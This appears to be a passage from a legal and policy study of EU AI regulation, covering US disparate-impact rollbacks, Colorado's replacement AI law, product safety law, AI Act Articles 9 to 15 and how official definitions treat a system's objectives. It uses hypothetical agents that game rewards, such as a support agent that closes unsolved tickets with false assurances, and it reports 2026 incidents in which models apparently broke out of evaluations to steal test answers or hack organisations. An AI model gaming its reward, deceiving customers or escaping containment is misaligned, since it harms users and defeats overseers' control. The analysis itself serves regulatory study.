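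The Justice Department changed its Title VI regulations in December 2025, and other departments followed. Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reported the Transportation Department's decision in June, and ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported a similar one in July. The health department has also issued a final rule, which KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) analysed in October. That rule is particularly relevant to the cost algorithm because hospitals commonly receive federal money. The health department can no longer rely on its Title VI regulations to challenge such a program for its effects alone.

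Credit rules have changed in a similar way. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test" from its main rule on credit discrimination, effective 21 July 2026. The bureau argued that the underlying statute does not authorise such a test. In Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule*, Brad Lipton, a former senior bureau official, called the change "an open invitation" to big companies to discriminate and said he hoped the courts would reject it.

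The most detailed legal argument is in the June 2026 opinion of the Office of Legal Counsel, which concluded that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional. Its main objection was that liability for unequal results pushes employers to take race into account. It cited *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had given firefighters a promotion exam on which white candidates did better than others, and it discarded the results for fear of a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court held that discarding them was itself unlawful discrimination, because the city lacked a strong basis to believe it would lose such a claim.

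The Office accepted that unequal results can be evidence, but only to "smoke out intentional discrimination". Employers would only have to show that a practice was a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. The Justice Department said in its announcement that employers could use aptitude tests or criminal background checks without risking liability merely because the results differ between groups.

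This reading would turn disparate impact from a test of results into evidence about reasons. It would also make a badly chosen objective much easier to defend. If a court applied the same standard to the health program, the hospital could answer that predicting cost is a rational way to plan a budget. No one has shown that the developers intended to discriminate, so the claim would probably fail. The Office's worry about quotas is serious, but changing what the program predicted did not require selecting patients by race.

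Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advises employers that the opinion lacks the force of law and that they can still face disparate-impact claims under Title VII. Such claims also remain possible under the Fair Housing Act and some state laws, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). In September, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance promising to continue enforcing civil rights protections (National Fair Housing Alliance, 2026).

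The EEOC may soon drop the four-fifths rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to withdraw the 1978 guidelines, which contain the rule, had gone to the White House for review. The federal regulatory agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. The EEOC stated that its withdrawal would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply the guidelines.

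### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have gone further than federal law by regulating discrimination by AI systems directly. It would have imposed a duty of care on developers and deployers of high-risk systems to avoid algorithmic discrimination. The Act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, about six weeks before the Act was due to start. The new law removes the duty of care, among other obligations, according to Ropes & Gray (2026).

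SB 26-189 covers automated technology that materially influences "consequential decisions" about consumers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes its main duties as transparency, documentation and consumer rights. Colorado has thus moved from a duty to prevent a bad result towards disclosure duties for companies and rights for the people affected. This brings its law closer to the GDPR's approach to automated decisions. General anti-discrimination law still applies.

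The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but enforcement may start later. Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged Colorado's AI legislation in court, and LawFuel reports that a stay on enforcement covers both the old law and the new one. The stay lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, and xAI does not have to file that request until the state has finished writing the detailed rules.

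## Which requirements came from product safety law?

Product safety law left few clear traces in the seven requirements of 2019, but it largely determined how the EU later turned them into binding rules. Its ability to catch a bad goal early is limited. Manufacturers have to look for dangers before anyone has suffered harm, but they look mainly at the uses they intend or can foresee, and the law mostly does not cover products that never reach the market.

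### From essential requirements to the CE marking

The New Legislative Framework, the EU's common scheme for product rules, began in 1985 as the "New Approach". Until then, European legislators had tried to agree on detailed technical specifications for each type of product, which could take many years. Under the New Approach, they set only general safety requirements and left the details to standards bodies. In 2008, the EU added common rules on conformity assessment and market surveillance and gave the scheme its present name. It covers products as different as toys, lifts and medical devices.

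Suppose a company wants to sell a garden shredder.

1. The law sets essential requirements. For machinery, one is that moving parts must not injure people who come near them.
2. At the Commission's request, European standards bodies write harmonised standards, which might specify how far the blades must be from the opening. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a shredder that follows it benefits from a presumption of conformity. Authorities then assume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. The company may choose another design, but it then has to show for itself that the design meets the requirements.
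3. The company analyses the risks, designs the shredder to reduce them and records all this in technical documentation.
4. It carries out a conformity assessment. For many products this is the manufacturer's own check, while some riskier ones need an independent testing organisation, called a notified body.
5. It signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE marking on the shredder. The marking is the company's own statement that the product complies, and no authority need have examined it.
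6. National market surveillance authorities can inspect the shredder once it is on sale. They can order the company to fix it, withdraw it from sale or recall it.

Most of this work comes before the first sale. That suits a shredder, which does much the same thing in its tenth year as in its first, but is less suitable for software that changes after the sale.

### How the framework reached AI

There is little evidence that the expert group took its requirement of technical robustness and safety from product safety law, despite the apparent resemblance. The draft cited no law on robustness or safety. Fallback plans are common in safety engineering generally, and the group did not adopt the distinctive procedures of product safety law, such as notified bodies or the CE marking.

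The Commission connected the trustworthy AI requirements to product safety law in February 2020 in its White Paper on Artificial Intelligence, a policy paper that invited comments on future legislation. Starting from the expert group's seven requirements, it proposed mandatory rules for high-risk AI on training data, record-keeping, information for users, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight, with extra rules for remote biometric identification. High-risk systems would need a conformity assessment before sale. The Commission observed that in many sectors no legislation specifically covered transparency, traceability or human oversight, so product law provided the procedure for these three requirements but not their content.

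The conformity assessment procedure may still have affected which requirements survived. The White Paper did not make societal and environmental well-being a mandatory requirement, and the final AI Act leaves environmental sustainability largely to voluntary codes of conduct. A conformity assessment checks whether a particular product meets the requirements, and it is hard to check in this way whether a product benefits society.

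On the same day, the Commission published a report on the safety and liability implications of AI, connected devices and robotics. Both papers pointed out that product law focused on risks present when a product is placed on the market, whereas updates and machine learning could create new ones later. The report also warned that self-learning products might make decisions that deviate from what their producers intended.

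That warning, which came within a year of the final guidelines, is close to the problem of learned goals. In response, the Commission suggested that manufacturers might need to repeat the risk assessment, a product law procedure, after important changes. It also suggested that human oversight, which was already on the expert group's list of requirements, might be necessary throughout a product's life. It did not suggest testing what a product had learned to pursue.

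### Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act applies all six steps of the framework to high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, or because its use is on a list that includes recruitment and credit scoring. Articles 9 to 15 contain the essential requirements, which the provider must meet. Some of them are meant to help deployers, the organisations that use the system.

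| AI Act article | Main duty of the provider | Nearest counterpart in product law |
|---|---|---|
| 9: risk management | Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout the system's life | Close: risk management for medical devices and machinery |
| 10: data | Use relevant and representative data, and look for bias | Weak: product law rarely dealt with the data behind a design |
| 11: technical documentation | Document the system before sale | Close: technical documentation for CE-marked products |
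| 12: record-keeping | Build in automatic logs of events | Partial: serial numbers help to trace a product but do not record what it did |
| 13: transparency | Tell deployers how the system works, how accurate it is and what risks it has | Close: instructions for use and safety warnings |
| 14: human oversight | Enable people to understand, override and stop the system | Partial: manual controls and emergency stops on machines |
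| 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Achieve appropriate levels of all three, consistently | Fairly close: reliable performance of medical devices and fault-tolerant machine controls |

The wording of Article 9 is the best evidence of borrowing. The European Commission's *Article 9* describes risk management as "a continuous iterative process planned and run throughout the entire lifecycle" of a system. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 has nearly the same phrase. Under both laws, the manufacturer or provider should first remove or reduce a risk through design, then protect people against what remains, and also supply information and, where appropriate, training. Both also require attention to the user's technical knowledge, experience, education and training. Nobody could derive such details from the Charter, so the drafters almost certainly took them from product law.

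The articles on data and human oversight come more from concerns about discrimination and automated decisions than from product safety law. This fits the view of legal scholars Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit that the Act combines the traditions of product safety and fundamental rights.

### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

The AI Act's definition of intended purpose resembles the one for medical devices. Both rely on the supplier's instructions and sales material, so a supplier that advertises a more ambitious use than its manual describes cannot expect authorities to look only at the manual. The AI Act also includes the specific context and conditions of use.

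The Act, as worded in Springlex's *Article 9 Risk management system*, defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use of a system "not in accordance with its intended purpose" that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The 2006 Machinery Directive had a similar definition based on "readily predictable human behaviour". For example, the supplier of a recruitment program intended to rank applicants for office jobs can probably foresee that some employers will use the same scores to decide whom to dismiss.

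Most of the other requirements depend on these two ideas. Article 9 requires the provider to identify the risks of using the system as intended, and to evaluate the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse. The provider must also test the system against metrics and thresholds "appropriate to the intended purpose". For example, an error rate of 5% may be acceptable in a program that sorts CVs by profession but not in one that looks for tumours. Article 8 requires providers to take the intended purpose and the state of the art into account when meeting all the requirements in Articles 9 to 15.

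Accuracy in this sense is how well a system does the job its provider assigned it, and robustness is whether it keeps doing that job when something goes wrong. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk systems should be "resilient to errors, inconsistencies and faults". Legal scholars still disagree about what such words require, and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies shortcomings in these provisions. But a system can be resilient in all these ways and still pursue the wrong goal. The Act's definition of an AI system refers to the system's own objectives, but Articles 9 to 15 set no standard for them.

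The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the definition of a safety component to give more weight to the provider's stated purpose. A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and under the recitals, the provider determines that purpose. Systems meant only for user assistance or convenience have no safety function. They can still count as safety components if their failure would endanger someone, so providers cannot avoid the rules just by describing a system as harmless.

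### The ticket agent in a conformity assessment

Customer support is not on the list of high-risk uses, so Articles 9 to 15 would not normally apply to the ticket agent. If they did, the supplier would assess the agent without a notified body, because only biometric systems on the list can currently require one.

The supplier has to state in the technical documentation what the system is designed to optimise, which would disclose that the agent earns a point for each closed ticket. The supplier would also have to choose its test metrics. If it counted closed tickets, the agent would score 100%, but this metric would be hard to defend because the sales material describes a tool for resolving support requests. If it counted solved tickets, the agent would score 70% and fail an 80% threshold, so the assessment would have detected at least a symptom of the wrong goal.

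An honest agent that solved the same 700 tickets and passed the other 300 to staff would also score 70%, so the metric does not show whether an agent lacks ability or has the wrong goal. If the supplier set the threshold at 65%, both agents would pass. To tell them apart, the supplier would have to count how many customers with the 300 hard tickets received a false assurance, which would be none for the honest agent and all 300 for the ticket agent. A careful supplier would run this test, which Article 9 allows but does not specifically require.

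The supplier would also need enough hard tickets in the test, since the two agents get the same results on easy ones.

The ticket agent would probably do well on a robustness test, because it closes hard tickets just as reliably when customers misspell words or send the same message twice. In this case consistency makes matters worse, because the agent closes those tickets without getting people a repair.

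Article 9 is also limited to risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A dead line is an inconvenience or an expense for most customers, but the agent's behaviour is dangerous for someone whose medical alarm depends on the line. A supplier who can foresee this danger must deal with it. Sending every customer with an alarm straight to a member of staff might reduce the risk to an acceptable level without changing the agent's goal.

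The rules on misuse would add little, since the broadband company is using the agent as its provider intended. Under *Recital 65*, providers should not have to retrain a system specifically to deal with foreseeable misuse. They must still address dangerous behaviour in normal use as part of their main duty to manage risks.

After the sale, the supplier would have to monitor the agent and evaluate any new risks that appeared in the data. If hundreds of customers complained again about closed tickets, the supplier might notice the pattern.

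### Late standards and later deadlines

A harmonised standard could limit suppliers' freedom to choose a convenient metric, for example by requiring suppliers of support agents to report false assurances separately from unsolved tickets. Standards are therefore one way to add tests of learned goals to the existing scheme without a new law, although the presumption of conformity covers only requirements already in the law.

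In 2023, the Commission requested standards for the AI Act on subjects that largely match Articles 9 to 15, but the work fell behind schedule. The European Union gave this delay and the slow appointment of national authorities among its main reasons for postponing the high-risk rules in the Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026. The rules for listed uses will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028.

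Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU mainly gave itself more time. That seems fair for Articles 9 to 15, whose basic approach has not changed. In 2025 the Commission also announced plans to revise the New Legislative Framework. The main aims included digital product documents and better rules for repair and reuse.

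### A harmful goal as a design defect

A product lawyer could object that none of this calls for a separate requirement about goals. If a car's brakes fail in the rain, the law treats them as defective without a special rule about rain, because they are dangerous in foreseeable conditions. Similarly, a system that has learned to pursue something harmful is dangerous because of how its maker designed and trained it. The Omnibus recitals support this reading by including "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the high-risk requirements address.

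The best legal authority is the Product Liability Directive of 2024, which applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving negligence, and it expressly counts software as a product. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court deciding this must consider the effect of the product's ability, if any, to keep learning or acquire new features after the sale. According to a recital, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

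Suppose the ticket agent passed hard tickets to staff when the supplier sold it, but it kept learning from its points and within six months had stopped passing them on. It then told a customer that her line was working when it was not. She fell at home, her medical alarm failed, and she lay injured for a day. Under the previous directive, from 1985, the supplier could have argued that the defect did not exist when the product was put into circulation. The new directive largely removes that defence where the defect comes from software still under the manufacturer's control. The customer would have to show that the agent was unsafe and that this made her injuries worse, but not what goal the agent was pursuing. In a technically complex case, the court could presume that the product was defective if she showed that this was likely.

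This is a strong argument for claims after an injury. But the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, so customers who only went without broadband could not claim under it. The supplier may also have a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. That defence would be weak for the ticket agent, because its reward was visible in the training code. It would be stronger for an agent that had unexpectedly learned to make customers say "thank you", at least until developers had reliable tests for such goals.

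Product law treats a wrong goal as one possible cause of danger. A supporter of this approach could argue that this is enough, because a goal that never endangers anyone matters little. That argument is reasonable if assessors can find the dangers without thinking about goals. Product law allows assessors to choose tests based on the goals a system might have, but does not require them to.

### Machines with self-evolving behaviour

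The 2023 Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, goes further than the liability rules. It covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour", and manufacturers must include in their risk assessment the hazards they can foresee from the way such a machine is meant to evolve. A notified body must assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. The control system must not cause the machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Where relevant, the machine must also be able to communicate what it is going to do and why.

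The limit on tasks is the closest that product law comes to a requirement about goals. A warehouse robot might earn a reward for each pallet it delivers. If it learns to save time by crossing an aisle reserved for staff, it leaves its movement space and breaks the rule. If it stays on its route but learns to drop pallets roughly to save time, it is still doing its defined task, though badly. The rule limits what a machine may do, but the machine can still pursue an unintended goal within those limits.

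Legislators wrote requirements about learned behaviour into the regulation while keeping to the product framework, which makes it harder to argue that product law categories ruled out any such requirement. But the regulation came four years after the expert group's 2019 list, so it is not evidence of what the group would have thought possible at the time.

Under the Omnibus, AI in machinery will come mainly under the Machinery Regulation rather than the AI Act. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the Commission must add the Act's high-risk requirements to the regulation through secondary legislation that applies by 2 August 2028. Requirements that began as the expert group's voluntary guidance will then be in the same annex as the rules on guards and emergency stops.

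### What happens before a product reaches the market

Most duties in product law apply only once a product is placed on the market or put into service, which leaves companies free to experiment. A prototype shredder in the manufacturer's workshop may be dangerous, but customers cannot buy it, and workplace safety law protects the staff. The AI Act similarly exempts research, testing and development before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

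An AI agent's goals form during training, well before any sale. The time before sale poses little danger with an ordinary product, because a prototype stays in the workshop until someone takes it out, but an AI agent with access to a computer network may get out by itself.

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, were responsible for the breach, which occurred during an internal evaluation (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The Next Web reported that the models broke out to steal the hidden answers to the test they were taking.

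The models' behaviour fits the pursuit of a high score better than an honest attempt at the test, though one incident is not enough to establish that they learned this goal. The behaviour also exposes a weakness in conformity assessment, which relies heavily on test results, because a good result is poor evidence that a system is safe if the system will cheat to get it.

Other companies had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed on 31 July that its models had hacked three organisations during testing, according to Fortune (2026). In September, Google reported that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

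The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as these. Developers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the office sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic in October. Lawyers immediately disagreed about whether the office had the power to act.

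Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays the Euronews report's main arguments. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it a stretch to claim that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that it becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Euronews reported that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

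The Commission also told Soares that the duties to manage systemic risk apply throughout a model's life, from the start of its main training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told her that there was no clear consensus about models still in testing, because the Act is "product legislation" built around placing products on the market and putting them into service. He compared this to product liability, where a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control without its consent. He suggested that for an AI model, a regulator might also need to look at what the company did to keep the model under its control.

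There are other ways to bring unreleased models within the Act. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, finds at least four readings that could cover a model a company uses only internally. Under one, a company puts a system into service by making it available for its own use in the EU. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) also argues that companies cannot assume such models are exempt. The law firm Weil, however, reads the Commission's guidance as generally leaving purely internal models outside the Act unless they are essential to a product or service or affect people's rights.

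The Commission's case seems considerably stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available, than for the unreleased internal research model. Yet OpenAI's technical report, which Andrš quotes, attributes "the broadest confirmed role" in the breach to the unreleased model. The Act may apply to only one of the two models, although both took part in the same attack.

The market trigger can also apply to people who pose much less risk. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics may become liable under the Act when they publish their work on platforms such as GitHub or Hugging Face. A doctoral student who uploads a small model might therefore have duties that a large company does not have while it tests a far more capable model in private.

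The AI Office had not opened formal proceedings by early December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Office could open them that month or in January, and that fines could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

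The requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. External evaluation could include tests of what a model is pursuing, but the Commission did not name such tests as a topic. Its scientific advisers had raised the subject with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, a few days before news of the requests broke. According to Euronews, they warned her that more capable models tend to drift further from their design objectives.

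## Where do the legal texts mention a system's own objectives?

The AI Act mentions a system's own objectives in its definition of an AI system, which determines what the Act covers. Its requirements for high-risk systems are based instead on the provider's intended purpose. Earlier official definitions of AI also mentioned objectives, and the most important change between versions was in who sets them.

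### A goal that people provide

The expert group (AI HLEG) defined AI in *A definition of AI* (2018), a short paper issued with its draft guidelines. The group started from a definition the Commission had proposed in April 2018, in which AI systems take actions "to achieve specific goals", and changed this to systems that act "given a complex goal". The final 2019 guidelines kept the new phrase, as a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory shows.

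The AI HLEG used "given" to mean given by people. It explained that current systems "do not define their own goals", though some that use machine learning have more freedom in how they achieve them. It listed a machine's ability to define its own purpose among the open challenges for general AI, meaning a system that can do most things humans can.

The paper's main example is a system that cleans a floor when it is dirty. Developers show it pictures of clean and dirty floors, and it learns to tell them apart. It will sometimes be wrong, and its accuracy is the percentage of correct answers. The paper also describes reinforcement learning, in which the system's goal is to maximise its reward over time.

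Suppose the developers reward a cleaning robot whenever its camera shows a clean floor. The robot could earn the reward by parking in front of a clean corner. The group's notion of accuracy covers a robot that mistakes a dirty floor for a clean one, but not one that recognises the dirt and turns away from it.

### How "human-defined" disappeared

In May 2019, a month after the final guidelines, the OECD adopted a definition that explicitly described a system's objectives as set by humans. Trincado Castán (2024) traces this wording into US law and through the negotiations on the AI Act.

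| Date | Text | Reference to objectives |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Commission policy paper on AI | "to achieve specific goals" |
| December 2018, April 2019 | Expert group's definition | "given a complex goal" |
| May 2019 | OECD Recommendation on AI | "for a given set of human-defined objectives" |
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal for the AI Act | The same as the OECD's |
| Late 2022 | Council's position on the Act | "a given set of objectives" |
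| June 2023 | Parliament's position on the Act | "for explicit or implicit objectives" |
| November 2023 | OECD's revised definition | The same as Parliament's |
| 2024 | AI Act, Article 3(1) | The same as Parliament's |

Parliament explained its wording in a recital, an introductory paragraph that helps courts interpret an EU law but creates no duties. It wanted to stress that a system can follow either "explicit human-defined objectives" or implicit ones. It added that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose in a specific context.

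In the same recital, Parliament called for a definition aligned with the work of international organisations, although the OECD's definition still contained "human-defined". Five months later, the OECD adopted Parliament's phrase. It called the revision a timely occasion to bring its definition and the EU's closer together, so each body may have influenced the other.

The final version, the EU AI Act's *Recital 12*, keeps both of Parliament's points but refers to "explicit defined objectives", without the word "human".

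The change probably had little effect on which systems the law covers. Almost every trained system has at least one objective that a person wrote down, such as a cost function or a reward, so it would have met the old definition too. At most, the new wording rules out an argument that a supplier might have made under the old one, that its system was not AI because the objective it really followed had come from training and no human had defined it.

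### Two kinds of implicit objective

In a note of 29 November 2023, the OECD said it made the edits to reflect a scientific consensus that a system's objectives can be explicit or implicit. Objectives are explicit if a developer programs them directly into the system, and implicit if they come from rules that a human specified or if the system can learn new objectives.

The note gives an example of each kind of implicit objective. Developers program a self-driving car to obey traffic rules, and its implicit objective is to protect lives, though it does not "know" this. A large language model such as ChatGPT acquires its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of its answers as the reward.

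These two examples are very different. People want traffic rules to protect lives, and the car may only be following those rules. ChatGPT picked up its objectives in training, whether or not anyone wanted them.

The ticket agent can also have implicit objectives in both senses. Suppose the supplier adds a rule that the agent must wait ten minutes before closing a ticket, so that customers have time to explain the problem. Giving them time is an implicit objective in the first sense, even if the agent only counts the minutes. If the agent has learned to make customers say "thank you", that is an implicit objective in the second sense. A goal requirement would involve comparing what people want with what the system has learned to pursue, and the term "implicit objective" is a poor basis for that comparison because it can refer to either.

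In its March 2024 explanatory memorandum, the OECD (2024) says the definition is meant to set out what counts as an AI system for the purposes of its Recommendation. A definition meant to set scope need not specify which objectives are acceptable.

### Floridi's objection

Luciano Floridi, who led the AI4People project from which the expert group took its principles, thought the OECD was wrong to drop "human-defined" from its definition of AI. In *On the Brussels-Washington Consensus About the Legal Definition of Artificial Intelligence*, Floridi (2023) argued that the phrase had correctly recognised that any goal pursued with AI is a human one, so if something goes wrong, one should look for the people behind the technology. He considered talk of what AI wants "silly at best", and at worst a way to distract from the responsibility of individuals and companies. He feared that without the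 phrase, the definition would let in science fiction about systems with selfish objectives of their own. He also suspected that the distinction between explicit and implicit objectives made no sense.

Floridi could point to recent agreement on the words "human-defined objectives". President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, used a definition from a 2020 US law that included them, and a 2022 international standard on AI terminology also contained them. The OECD removed them from its own definition nine days after the executive order.

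Floridi's concern about responsibility is serious, but the AI Act does not assign responsibility through its definition of AI. The provider of a high-risk system has the same duties whether the system's objective came from its code or its training data. In the ChatGPT example, people did choose the text and give the feedback, as Floridi might reply, but choosing how to train a system does not determine everything it learns. The supplier set closing tickets as its agent's objective, but the agent was following a different one, which was to get thanked.

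### The Commission's guidelines of July 2025

The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give the fullest official account of a system's objectives. They divide the definition into seven elements, and objectives are the fourth.

Paragraph 24 describes explicit objectives as goals that the developer encodes directly, for example as a cost function, a probability or a cumulative reward, so they are specified objectives. Implicit objectives are unstated goals that one can deduce "from the behaviour or underlying assumptions of the system". The European Commission adds that they may arise from training data or from the system's interaction with its environment. Implicit objectives are thus very close to learned goals, and they include goals that a system acquires after the sale.

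Paragraph 25 distinguishes a system's objectives from its intended purpose. Objectives are "internal to the system" and concern the tasks it performs and their results. The intended purpose is "externally oriented" and includes the setting in which people are meant to use the system and how they must operate it. In the Commission's example, the objectives of a company's virtual assistant may be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately and with few failures, while its intended purpose might be to help one department with certain tasks. To fulfil that purpose, the assistant also needs suitable documents, good instructions and a place in the department's workflow.

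In this example the objectives and the purpose differ but don't conflict, because accurate answers help the department even though they aren't enough on their own. The ticket agent's internal objective is to close tickets, while its intended purpose is to resolve support requests. The two conflict whenever a ticket is hard. Recital 12 allows for objectives that differ from the intended purpose, so it covers this case too, but the Commission does not discuss such a conflict or what a provider should do about one.

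Even within the definition, the reference to objectives excludes almost nothing, because any program that does something useful has at least an implicit objective. The European Commission places some established optimisation methods, such as linear regression, outside the definition because of their limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output, even though such a method minimises an error and so has an explicit objective. Trincado Castán likewise considers autonomy and the ability to infer to be the key elements.

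In paragraph 21, the European Commission also links autonomy to the provider's duties. It calls the level of autonomy an important consideration when a provider designs human oversight or risk-mitigation measures, though the provider considers it in the context of the intended purpose. The Commission makes no similar remark about objectives.

### Do any duties depend on a system's objectives?

The definition could still matter if another part of the Act imposed a duty concerning objectives, but the classification of systems does not. Trincado Castán explains that the Act sorts systems into risk categories by their intended use, which made general-purpose models hard to classify because they have many possible uses. Under this scheme, a recruitment program is high-risk regardless of the objectives it has learned.

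The requirement for high-risk systems that most directly concerns objectives is the duty to document what the system is designed to optimise. A supplier meets it by writing down the reward, because the Act does not require the objective to be a good one. The words "designed to" also limit the duty to specified objectives, so the supplier would not have to report that its agent had learned to seek thanks.

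Article 10 requires providers to consider the assumptions behind their data, in particular what the data are supposed to measure. This duty could expose a poorly specified objective. A provider of the US health program would have had to ask whether the cost of a patient's care measures the need for it. The question is useful before training, but answering it does not show what the system later learned.

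Article 14 requires providers to design a system so that the people overseeing it can detect anomalies and unexpected performance. This helps them detect an unwanted goal only if the goal leads to behavior that looks unexpected.

The rules on changes after the sale also depend on the intended purpose. An unplanned change is a "substantial modification", and requires a new conformity assessment, if it affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. If a system learns a new goal in use but the provider's manual stays the same, the new goal alone is not a substantial modification.

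According to Recital 12, a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose, and Article 9 requires providers to identify foreseeable risks. A lawyer could combine the two to argue that providers should foresee such a difference and check for it. The argument is good when the difference could endanger someone's health, safety or fundamental rights, and a court might well accept it. But the provider could still meet the duty by reducing the risk without changing the system's objective.

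The word "objective" appears in one binding rule, the ban on manipulative AI in Article 5, which applies to all AI systems. The ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, where this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. "Objective" here could mean the system's own objective. Authorities have little need to decide, because they can rely on the effect instead, and an objective without likely harm is not enough for a breach.

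The concept of a system's objectives is therefore part of the test for whether the Act applies. None of the duties for high-risk systems requires the provider to find out which objectives a system has learned to pursue, or to show that they match its intended purpose.

### Near misses in the 2018 draft

The expert group came closer to a requirement about a system's goals in several passages of its 2018 draft, even though it assumed that people supply those goals. The assumption appears in a footnote on levels of autonomy, where even a system with "operational autonomy", the fourth of five levels, sets only its actions or plans once it has its goals.

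The High-Level Expert Group on AI defined safety as making sure that a system does "what it is supposed to do" and causes no harm to users, resources or the environment. This definition concerns the system's behaviour, although it compares that behaviour with what people want. In a month of easy tickets, the ticket agent does exactly what it is supposed to do. On a stricter reading, the system must do so in every situation it might face. An assessor would then need some idea of the agent's goal to know which situations to test, but the draft does not mention this. Its advice on testing, that a system should behave as intended throughout its life cycle, has the same limit.

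In the passage on robustness, the group described hacking as a case in which a system will "purposefully follow a different course of action than its original purpose". The group thus considered deliberate departures from a system's purpose, but in this passage an attacker causes them. A supplier could satisfy the requirement by keeping attackers out, which would not change what the system had learned in training.

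The requirement on human autonomy came closest to prescribing what a system's goal should be. The High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote that systems meant to help a user must support the user's preferences and make the user's wellbeing, as the user defines it, central to how they function. The group was thinking of recommender systems and personal assistants, which can steer people's choices. If the rule applied to the ticket agent, rewarding it for closing tickets would be hard to defend, since a customer with a dead line wants the line repaired. The rule would therefore cover a badly chosen specified objective, but it would not require anyone to check whether a system given a well-chosen objective had learned to pursue it.

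The group also discussed how to build goals into systems that sense their surroundings, plan and then act. It suggested integrating "ethical goals and requirements" at the sensing stage so that the plans would respect them. Alternatively, developers could set boundaries on behaviour and have a separate process monitor them. The design was one of several optional methods, and the group acknowledged that most systems might implement it only in part. It also suits systems with distinct modules better than neural networks, where developers cannot insert a goal at one stage and assume that the rest of the system follows it.

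The sentence on sparse feedback, under the heading on AI autonomy, comes closest to a test of a learned goal. Suppose another support agent can see customers' contracts and is rewarded for high customer ratings. At first the company surveys every customer, and the agent solves their problems. Later the company surveys only customers with expensive contracts, and the agent starts sending everyone else the stock answer. The agent was evidently aiming for ratings, which the company could not have known while it surveyed everyone. The draft's sentence seems to require the supplier to test the agent with fewer surveys before the sale, which could have revealed this.

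The sentence still falls short of a goal requirement because it covers only one change in circumstances. The original ticket agent would pass, since hard tickets, not fewer points, reveal its goal. An agent might also do worse with fewer ratings because it has less information to learn from, and the draft does not distinguish that failure from a wrong goal. The group may have had only the loss of information in mind, since it gave the problem one sentence and no example.

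## Do lists written elsewhere show the same inheritance?

The expert group worked in a legal system that already had detailed rules on data, discrimination and products. Lists from elsewhere help test how much this mattered, because their drafters worked under different laws or from other templates. The contents of these lists vary a good deal, but nearly all of them lack a goal requirement.

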